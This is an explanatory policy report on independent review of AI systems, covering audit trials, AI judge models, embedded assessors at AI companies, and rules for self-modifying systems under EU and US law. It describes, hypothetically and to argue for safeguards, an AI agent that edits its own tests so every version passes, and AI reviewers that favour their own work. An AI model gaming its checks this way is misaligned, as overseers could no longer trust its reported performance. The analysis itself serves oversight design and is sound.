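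Those safeguards hadn't worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Other technicians repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings were falsely within the legal limit.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

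- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, so better audits seem to have helped mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

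Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to more competent auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers expect the changes to depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor.

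New York City's bias audits and the AI Act's notified bodies share a weakness with Gujarat's old system, because the company usually chooses and pays the assessor. A city could apply the trial's reforms to bias audits by assigning the auditors, paying them from a fund vendors contribute to, and having someone else recalculate a fifth of the ratios. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put their reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but those benefits came from cleaner air and water, so we can infer little from them about AI.

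The method transfers less well to the rest of an AI review. A second technician can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a recruiter has enough time to oversee a hiring tool. The Gujarat auditors also mostly failed to report, or even look for, something they knew how to measure, so we can learn from their trial about the effect of a reviewer's stake in the result, but very little about blind spots. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the technicians who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with auditors.

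### Certifying breast implants

The AI Act borrows its notified bodies from EU product law, where they had a notorious failure involving Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP's implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP had hired as its notified body, approved and monitored PIP's quality system for more than a decade.

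Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid evidence of the fraud before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors didn't test the implants or check PIP's purchase records, which could have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved gel. French public inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

In a case brought by a German patient, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply.

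Because PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, the certifier had a commercial reason not to be too suspicious. But PIP might also have fooled a publicly funded inspector who announced every visit and read only the paperwork. The case is consistent with the results from Gujarat, but it doesn't show that payment caused the failure. EU medical-device law has since required notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests during them, but does not expressly require unannounced visits.

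### AI models as reviewers

An organisation could also use one AI model to review another's work. For example, a bank might have one language model summarise loan applications and a second check the summaries for mistakes. The second model costs little, and its review isn't affected by boredom or a financial interest in the launch, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

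Recent studies suggest that different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a bank that picked the two best models could end up with two reviewers that make similar mistakes.

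*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how much a panel of models is worth. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

**effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)**

By this formula, nine judges whose errors have a measured correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Two judges with the same correlation are worth about 1.4 independent judges by the same formula.

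Suppose each model in the bank example gets a yes-or-no check wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong 4% of the time, as with the two people who check a face-recognition match. With a correlation of 0.391, both are wrong about 10% of the time (0.04 + 0.391 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the second model catches about half of the first one's mistakes instead of four-fifths. That may be worth the price, but the bank shouldn't count the second model's check as an independent review.

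Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The study attributes the gap to correlated errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But a vote may trail the best model simply because it includes weaker ones.

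Models may also favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, though the models tested are now old. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Buying an AI reviewer from a different company may therefore not be enough to avoid the bias.

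A second model is more useful if it has other evidence to work from. If it compares the income in a summary with the figure on the payslip, it can catch an error that it would have accepted from the summary alone. The bank could also send a loan officer every case on which the models disagree. Cases on which they agree would still need spot checks. In the nine-judge study, the judges were all right or all wrong on 341 items, and they were all wrong on 15% of those.

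### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading AI companies recently began letting outside assessors work inside them. These arrangements are voluntary and cover the companies' most advanced models, not credit-scoring or hiring tools. But they address the same problem of how an outsider can learn enough about a system to review it without becoming too close to its developer.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

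| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Length | Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove some non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
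| Openness about limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research can publish the conditions and limits of its work |
| Who chose the assessors | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Access has already led to some public disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR may also have had some influence before it began working inside the company. After reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

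Redaction makes such findings hard for anyone else to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't repeat the assessment as the engineering colleges repeated the readings in Gujarat.

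Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the arrangement began that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The reviewers' public disagreement, though fairly mild, is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This objection is harder to answer, because plants in the Gujarat trial could not dismiss auditors whose readings they disliked.

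OpenAI's assessors have less freedom to investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. An agreed scope helps a small team finish in six weeks, but the assessors may miss a problem that nobody thought to include.

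Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. An assessor who finds a serious problem can embarrass the company by publishing it, but neither company's published terms appear to let an assessor stop a model's release. JPMorgan's Model Review Group at least had the formal power to refuse approval.

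### Which parts of independence help

The case for having someone other than the company choose and pay outside reviewers is fairly strong, provided that part of the reviewers' work is also repeated by someone else. The evidence is a randomised trial, although it comes from another field. It also suggests that the 2026 US guidance lost something useful when the agencies removed pay from the things a bank should check.

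The evidence for separate reporting lines inside a company is much weaker. JPMorgan's review failed despite them, but one case can't show how many bad models separate reviewers have stopped at other banks, since those models rarely make the news. None of these studies compares a bank's validation department with equally skilled reviewers who work alongside the developers, so the agencies' claim that rigour matters more than structure is plausible but untested.

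Whatever the structure, reviewers need the power to delay a launch. At JPMorgan, reviewers had already written down that the spreadsheets were error-prone, but the bank used the model anyway. A bank can give reviewers this power by keeping a new scoring system out of use until they confirm that the developers have fixed the serious faults. This may delay some good systems, and managers will complain.

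## When a system that changes itself needs a fresh review

Reviewers who can delay a launch can examine a finished version of the system. Some AI systems keep changing after launch, without a person making each change. With no further review, the original approval would soon no longer match the system in use. But if every change needed a new review, nobody could use a system that updates itself overnight.

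The EU's AI Act, US medical-device law and EU banking law all allow some changes without a new review, but they differ on who decides which changes are exempt.

### Four ways a system can change itself

Take the recruitment tool that scores applicants from 0 to 100. Its maker could let it change in any of these ways:

- Scheduled retraining. Every January, an automated process trains the same kind of model on the past twelve months' applications.
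- Continuous learning. The tool adjusts its scoring slightly whenever a recruiter invites or rejects someone, so Tuesday's version differs from Monday's.
- Automatic replacement. The process compares several models, perhaps including a new language model from a supplier, and switches to whichever does best on a test.
- Rewriting by an agent. An AI agent reads recruiters' complaints and edits the tool's code, its prompts (the written instructions to the language model inside it) or the tests that new versions have to pass.

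When a system is retrained on a schedule, a reviewer can examine the method, the type of data and the test in advance. The reviewer can do the same for a system that learns continuously, but that system may score real applicants before anyone has tested its latest version. When one model replaces another, the method may change completely, and the test may be the only thing that stays the same. If an agent can also edit the tests, anything the reviewer approved may later change.

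### Approving versions that don't exist yet

Supporters of approval in advance point out that a system nobody updates gets worse. If a retailer moves half its sales online, a hiring tool trained on older applications will keep favouring applicants with experience at the till. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, warns that companies may avoid improving their systems if each improvement could require new compliance work. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules, gave support or input to the paper's series, though CERRE says the views are the author's own.

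The objection to advance approval is that nobody can yet test a model that will be trained on future applications. A reviewer who approves such a model in advance is approving a procedure for making and testing it. That may be enough if the test is good, but how often the procedure runs also matters.

Suppose one new version in ten is seriously unfair to some group of applicants, and the test misses 5% of those versions. Each update then has a 0.5% chance of putting an unfair version into use (0.1 × 0.05). If the updates are independent, the chance of putting at least one unfair version into use in a year is about 6% with monthly updates and 23% with weekly ones. A test that is adequate for a tool retrained once a year can therefore be inadequate for one retrained every night.

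### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning either an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change of intended purpose. The rule applies even if the modified system stays with the same customer.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together, these changes to the tool's purpose, data and functions are probably a substantial modification.

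CERRE finds other changes harder to classify. The HR department might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, which could make it slightly less accurate for some groups. The department might also use the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets rejected without changing the code. Or the vendor might replace the tool's language model with a newer one.

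These cases depend largely on whether the change "affects" compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, so it is hard to know whether a fall from 85% to 83% matters. Recital 128, reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, which doesn't help much with retraining. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

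artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* criticises the definition as vague. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page shows, but none appear to have come out by early December. CERRE suggests that they include lists of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical software already does. It also wants them written for engineers as much as for lawyers, which is sensible, since an engineer usually decides whether to release an update.

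A new assessment may take less work than the first. According to CERRE, the Commission's product guide doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. For example, the vendor may not need to retest the stop button if it changes only how the tool reads uploaded CVs.

A customer or other third party may also take on the provider's obligations by substantially modifying a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. A retailer that lets its own AI agent rewrite the recruitment tool could therefore become responsible for the new assessment. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change.

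### Changes that the provider plans in advance

Article 43(4)'s exception for planned changes covers only high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into service. Recital 128 describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

A tool that retrains once a year may not "continue to learn" in that sense. Its provider can still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment.

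For changes determined in advance, Annex IV of the Act asks for a detailed description, together with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. "We may improve the model from time to time" would hardly satisfy that. A useful entry for the recruitment tool could say that:

- the tool retrains every January on the previous year's applications from the same employers, and adds no new types of data
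- a new version goes into use only if it is at least 85% accurate overall, and no more than three points less accurate for applicants with career gaps
- the old version stays in use if the new one fails.

The provider must also tell deployers about the planned changes in the instructions for use, so the employer's recruiters should know in December that scores may shift in January.

A provider has a reason to describe its plans broadly, because doing so may spare it later assessments. CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so nobody outside the company has to read the description before the system goes on sale. If a notified body has certified the system, the provider must inform it of planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether those changes require a new assessment.

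The other two kinds of self-change fit this scheme less well. A vendor can foresee that its supplier will release a better language model next year, but it can't assess that model now. CERRE argues that changes made through continuous learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and the same limit makes sense for a replacement model. The vendor would have to state in advance which tests any new model must pass, including tests for errors that the old model never made.

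The vendor could list the files and prompts that an agent may edit, but not the edits themselves. An agent that can edit the tool's main prompt might add a line asking for shorter explanations, which is harmless, or a line deducting ten points for any career gap, which could discriminate against people who have been ill. The list would allow both. If the agent can also rewrite the tests, the vendor can hardly claim to have a technical solution that keeps the tool compliant.

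### Feedback loops and monitoring

Systems that learn from their own results can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the recruitment tool gives low scores to applicants with career gaps, and recruiters read only the top twenty CVs, so they invite nobody with a gap. The tool then learns from those invitations and lowers such applicants' scores further.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain. The vendor could, for instance, have recruiters judge a random 5% of applications without seeing the scores, and let the tool learn only from those. This would slow the learning and take up recruiters' time, but it would give the tool some data that its own scores hadn't influenced.

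Annual retraining can produce the same loop if the training data include last year's shortlists. The specific duty in Article 15 mentions only systems that continue to learn, so a vendor might argue that it doesn't cover annual retraining. The Act's general requirements on data and bias would still apply.

After the tool goes on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to check that it still complies. The system's logs must also help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, covers collecting, reviewing and acting on this information. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the level. Two providers with identical tools could therefore monitor them equally well but disagree about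 when a tool should be stopped.

### Systems made of several parts

The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked components as one system for the purpose of deciding whether it is high-risk, not for assessing later changes. But if several components form one system at the start, it would be odd to examine an update to one of them without considering its effect on the others.

CERRE shows why with a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest an anaesthetic dose, and the third uses it to set the threshold for a ward alarm. The fourth helps allocate beds, partly based on the third system's output.

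The first vendor then retrains its system on more recent patients, as it had planned, and the estimates for elderly people become more accurate. Judged alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the second and third vendors tested their systems with the old estimates. If the update lowers a patient's rating from high-risk to medium-risk, the ward system may sound the alarm later. Its performance may get worse even though nobody has changed that system.

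Under Article 72, monitoring must include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, so the vendors should be looking for this. CERRE says it isn't obvious where the substantial modification lies in such a chain, or who is responsible for it. The hospital is probably best placed to notice, because only it sees all four systems, but it may lack the staff to test them together. The problem would be easier if one company sold all four as a single product, because the same provider would be responsible for the whole.

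### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without seeking authorisation again.

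The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025, with the same three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. It also states how often changes will happen and whether software will make them automatically.
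2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the criteria that each new version must meet.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant drop in false alarms and allows sensitivity, the share of real emergencies detected, to fall by no more than a set margin. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. If the retrained version halves the false alarms and is certain to detect at least 88% of emergencies,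 the manufacturer can release it.

In a second scenario, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. That might be a great improvement, but the plan didn't include it or say how to test it, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission before selling the software for that purpose.

The main limit on a predetermined change control plan is that it can't change the device's intended use. It can cover better accuracy from retraining, data from new makes of scanner, or sometimes use in a particular group of patients within the original population. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and a change to the plan itself will usually need a new submission.

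The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it regards these updates as more complex and suggests that manufacturers define clear boundaries for them. A plan could probably cover continuous learning within a narrow range. It is much harder to see how a plan could cover an agent that chooses its own changes, since the manufacturer couldn't list those changes in advance.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the protocol that they will record a failed test and not release the update. They may test again if they find that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment. This exception is reasonable, but a manufacturer eager to release an update could be tempted to find such a cause. The FDA also wants manufacturers to keep test data away from developers, and asks how they will prevent bias if they use the same data repeatedly. A team that sees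 its results on the same 500 patients every month can gradually fit the software to those patients.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. The August version of the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart to help companies decide when they still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

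There is little public evidence on how well the plans work. The FDA says most of the plans it has reviewed were for machine-learning devices, so companies do use them, but its 2024 guidance gives no numbers and only hypothetical examples. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe each device's plan, which would let researchers count the devices that have one. Updates that failed their tests would be harder to count, because manufacturers keep those records in their own quality systems.

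### Thresholds for changes to banks' models

Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that uses its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold needs its supervisor's permission before it makes a material change to that model. Other changes require only notification, according to *The EBA Streamlines Supervisory Approvals for IRB Model Changes* (2026), a note by the consultancy iason.

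Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014 distinguishes material changes from others partly by the kind of change and partly by its effect on risk-weighted exposure, the risk-adjusted loan value that determines a bank's capital requirement. A change to a credit-risk model is material if it lowers this figure by at least 1.5% for the bank's lending as a whole, or by at least 15% for the loans the model covers. The bank must notify the supervisor two months before introducing a change that isn't material but lowers the figure for those loans by at least 5%. It can report smaller changes afterwards.

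Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposure, €4 billion of which comes from a model for small-business loans. If a new version of the model cuts that €4 billion to €3.6 billion, a 10% reduction, the bank only has to give notice. A cut to €3.3 billion is a 17.5% reduction and needs permission. The 1.5% test matters more for large models. If the bank's mortgage model accounts for €25 billion, a cut of €1.5 billion is only 6% of that but 1.5% of the bank's total, and is therefore material.

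Only decreases count towards these thresholds, because supervisors worry about banks holding too little capital. A new version that rated every self-employed borrower as riskier would raise the figure and pass the numerical test, even if it was unfair. The thresholds also measure only the total effect. If a change made ratings much harsher for half the borrowers and much more lenient for the other half, the total might not change. The lists of material changes by kind may cover some of these cases.

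The rules are due to become more lenient. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) would make supervisors rely more on numerical thresholds and treat fewer changes as material. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026), a complete redesign would always be material, while most other changes would be material only if they crossed a threshold. On 30 March 2026, the EBA sent the draft to the Commission, which must adopt it before it can become law. The 2014 thresholds were in force at the time.

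The EBA's reason is practical. Banks reported so many material changes that supervisors struggled to process them, which delayed new models. A model that waits a year for permission may be out of date when it arrives, so strict review can itself keep a worse model in use. (Banks' market-risk models, which estimate possible trading losses, have their own materiality rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on RTS for materiality assessment for alternative internal model changes* (2025).)

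### Who sets the limits and who checks them

| | AI Act | FDA plan | EU bank models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The provider, in its technical documentation | The manufacturer proposes them and the FDA authorises them | EU law, the same for every bank |
| Who checks that a change stays inside them | Usually the provider; a notified body if it certified the system | The manufacturer, using the authorised tests | The bank calculates the effect and reports the change to its supervisor |
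| What happens if it doesn't | A new conformity assessment, if the change is a substantial modification | The manufacturer keeps the old version or makes a new submission | The bank needs permission before using the new version |

Under all three methods, the company that wants to make the change does the first check. The methods differ mostly in how much freedom they give the company. A bank can dispute whether a change falls under one of the listed kinds, but not whether 17.5% exceeds a 15% threshold. A medical-device manufacturer has to meet criteria that the FDA has read. A provider under the AI Act may be checking its update against a limit it set itself.

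The FDA's method seems the best of the three for scheduled retraining, because its limits can reflect the harm that matters for each device. A single percentage can't do that for both an intensive-care alarm and a recruitment tool. But the agency has to read every plan, and the EBA's experience suggests that this work can build up quickly. The AI Act avoids that backlog by leaving most plans unread until an authority asks for them.

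A harmonised standard could narrow the gap without creating a queue for outside review. It could require every recruitment tool's plan to state a minimum accuracy, a maximum difference between groups and a way to restore the previous version. Providers would still assess their own tools, but a market surveillance authority could spot a missing limit in minutes.

### When many small changes add up

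Suppose the recruitment tool retrains every three months, and each new version is allowed to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last for applicants with career gaps. The tool starts at 85% accuracy for this group. After three years and twelve updates, each within the limit, it could be at 73%. If the limit were three points below the version the provider first assessed, no permitted update could take the tool below 82%.

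The FDA's guidance largely adopts that solution. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, and assess the cumulative effect of all planned changes. US law also limits drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the older one as it was before any changes under that plan. The updated version can become the basis for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

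Comparing a new version with the original can still mislead if the patients change. Suppose the intensive-care software detected 90% of emergencies when the FDA authorised it, but hospitals now treat older patients, for whom the original would detect only 80%. A new version that detects 79% is within two points of the original on today's patients, but well below the 90% doctors were promised. The plan therefore also needs a fixed minimum detection rate, such as 88%.

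EU banks may not split one material change into several smaller ones to avoid the threshold, and iason's note says the EBA's draft also covers how banks combine changes when they test them. Changes that really are separate are harder to deal with. If the model for small-business loans changes three times for three different reasons, and each change lowers the risk-weighted exposure by 14%, the exposure falls from €4 billion to about €2.5 billion. That is a 36% drop, though each change is below the 15% threshold. All three are still large enough to require advance notice, so the supervisor would know about them and could ask the bank to explain the series.

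The AI Act has no express rule on accumulated changes. A provider that states its limits on changes relative to the first assessed version will catch them, but Article 43(4) does not clearly require this. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of whether small updates have together become a substantial modification, while weighing the extra burden on companies. The suggestion is notable because CERRE's paper had input from large technology companies.

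A periodic check also catches drift that stays just under a simple limit. Suppose the tenth update takes the recruitment tool just past its limit. The provider could go back to the ninth version and claim to comply, although nearly all the drift would remain. If a check were required every year, regardless of the latest update, the provider would have to justify the tool's total change from the original.

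The check needn't cost much for a tool of this kind. The provider could keep a copy of the version it first assessed, run both that copy and the current version on the same 1,000 applications, and count how many people would get a different result. Some of these changes would not show up in accuracy figures, because two versions can both be 85% accurate but make mistakes about different people. If each quarterly update changed the result for 3% of applicants, up to 36% could have a different result after three years, or fewer if some changes cancelled out.

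A large difference wouldn't prove that the current version is worse, since it may have corrected the original's mistakes. Someone would have to read a sample of the applications where the two versions gave different results. If the tool learns continuously, the provider would also need to save a copy at regular intervals, or there would be nothing to compare.

An agent that edits tests can defeat this check as well. It might lower the pass mark by half a point each month, or remove the few test applications the tool always gets wrong. Every version would then pass, and the record would show steady performance. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep the tool's original version, the original test and the test applications where the agent can't change them, and have a person approve any new test before it replaces the old one.

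## A self-modifying credit-scoring pipeline under EU and US rules

Suppose a US national bank with $60 billion in assets makes personal loans in Ohio and, through a subsidiary bank in Dublin, in Ireland. One system scores applicants in both places. Its statistical model was trained on past loans to weight income, debts and missed payments. The Dublin subsidiary had the system developed and put it into service under its own name in January 2028, after the start date for the EU's high-risk rules. The subsidiary is therefore both provider and deployer under the AI Act.

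A self-modifying pipeline keeps the system up to date. At first it only retrains the model weekly. Later it adopts a new type of model and new data by itself. Finally, a language-model agent rewrites the pipeline, including the tests a new version must pass before it goes into use.

The AI Act would still cover the Irish loans if the pipeline ran on servers in Ohio. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. The Act presumably doesn't cover the parent's scores for people in Ohio.

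The EU and US rules also cover different models. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page excludes systems that only monitor existing loans from the high-risk class, but SR 26-2, the 2026 US guidance, can apply to them.

### Duties that banks can meet through financial rules

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for developing and monitoring their AI. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen things this system must include. A bank fulfils ten of them by complying with the internal-governance rules in EU financial services law. The ten include procedures for handling modifications and for testing the AI before, during and after development. The Dublin subsidiary can therefore use the committee that already approves its model changes.

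It must meet the Act's own requirements for a risk management system, monitoring after launch, and procedures for reporting serious incidents. As deployer, the subsidiary fulfils its monitoring duty by following financial rules and keeps the system's logs with its other financial records. None of these provisions covers the conformity assessment or Article 14 on human oversight, so both apply in full.

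A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes these provisions as "limited derogations" to avoid overlaps, and extends them to insurers. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is sensible, but bank governance rules exist largely to keep banks financially sound. A committee that checks only whether a new version will increase losses may approve one that wrongly refuses credit to more women on maternity leave.

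The Act partly guards against this because its own risk management duty still applies and banks must take harmonised standards into account. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the draft standard on quality management as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. The subsidiary could use the standard to find questions that its committee doesn't ask. If the Ohio parent were the provider instead, it might not qualify for the relief, because the relief is for institutions subject to EU financial services law.

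### Weekly retraining within fixed limits

Every Sunday the pipeline retrains the model on the latest loans and tests it on a fixed set of 10,000 past loans. A new version goes into use only if it would refuse no more than 10% of the customers who repaid, and no more than 12% of the self-employed among them. It also must not reverse the first version's decision in more than 5% of cases.

If the subsidiary planned all this in its initial assessment, a version within the limits needs no new one.

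If someone releases a version that breaches a limit, the European Commission's *Recital 128* page calls for a new assessment when the change "may affect" compliance, while the Act's definition requires that compliance "is affected". Only the definition is binding, but a cautious bank would still follow the recital because it can't know a change's effect before testing it.

In the US, the score is a model under SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that the timing and frequency of validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes, but they don't ask for validation of every retraining. If each weekly version needed six weeks of a validator's time, the bank would need 312 weeks a year (52 × 6), or about seven validators for one model. The practical reading is that validators examine the retraining method and its limits thoroughly once, then monitor the versions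 it produces.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder than usual. By the time the bank knows which of the first version's borrowers defaulted within a year, it will have released about fifty more versions. The validators would need to use earlier signs, such as missed first payments, and pool results from many versions.

SR 26-2 covers almost everything in this first stage. The program that starts the retraining on Sundays isn't a model, because it only follows a fixed rule, but a validator would still want to know that it picks the right data. The engineer who built the pipeline could carry out the EU assessment. Under SR 26-2, a colleague from another modelling team is probably independent enough to review routine retraining.

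Suppose the system refuses a self-employed woman in Cork on Friday, a new version takes over on Sunday, and she complains on Tuesday. A loan officer must be able to interpret her score and reverse the refusal. If the officer runs her application again, the new version may approve it, and nobody will learn why the old one refused it. The officer needs either the old version or a record of the data and reasons behind its score. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't expressly cover old versions of the model.

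### A new model type and new data

In March the pipeline detects that a neural network that also uses applicants' card payment data predicts defaults better than the old model. The pipeline switches to the neural network automatically.

If the subsidiary hadn't planned for the switch, it almost certainly needs a new conformity assessment. The switch changes the software architecture, which is an example Recital 128 gives, and CERRE lists new kinds of data among the changes that can alter a system's risks. Card payments might show that a woman has bought a pram, and the network could learn that people who buy prams often earn less for a while. The network may also be harder for loan officers to interpret, which matters under Article 14.

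The purpose still seems to be consumer credit, but the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its documents, including "the specific context and conditions of use". If the provider wrote in the instructions that the system relies only on credit records, an authority could argue that using card data changes the intended purpose too.

The subsidiary could have planned for some of these changes by naming three model types and two data sources, testing the combinations, and letting the pipeline choose among them. That would fit the exception for planned changes fairly well. A plan to adopt "whatever predicts best" would not fit, because nobody would have assessed the resulting model. Without a suitable plan, the pipeline would have to keep using the old model while people completed the new assessment.

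SR 26-2 supports the same conclusion, since validation should generally come before a model's first use. The agencies don't state that a replacement of this kind is a new model, but validators are meant to examine a model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and the pipeline has changed all of these. If theory doesn't help much in assessing a neural network, validators may compare it with another model or use interpretability measures. They could score the 10,000 past loans with both models and read the files where the results differ. Better predictions alone would hardly count as an "urgent business need" to use the model before validation.

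The US validators might not look for the pram problem, because SR 26-2 defines model risk by its financial consequences. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) lists among earlier documents the withdrawn 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance as well as soundness. Fair-lending law still applies, but the bank has to make a fair-lending check part of the validation.

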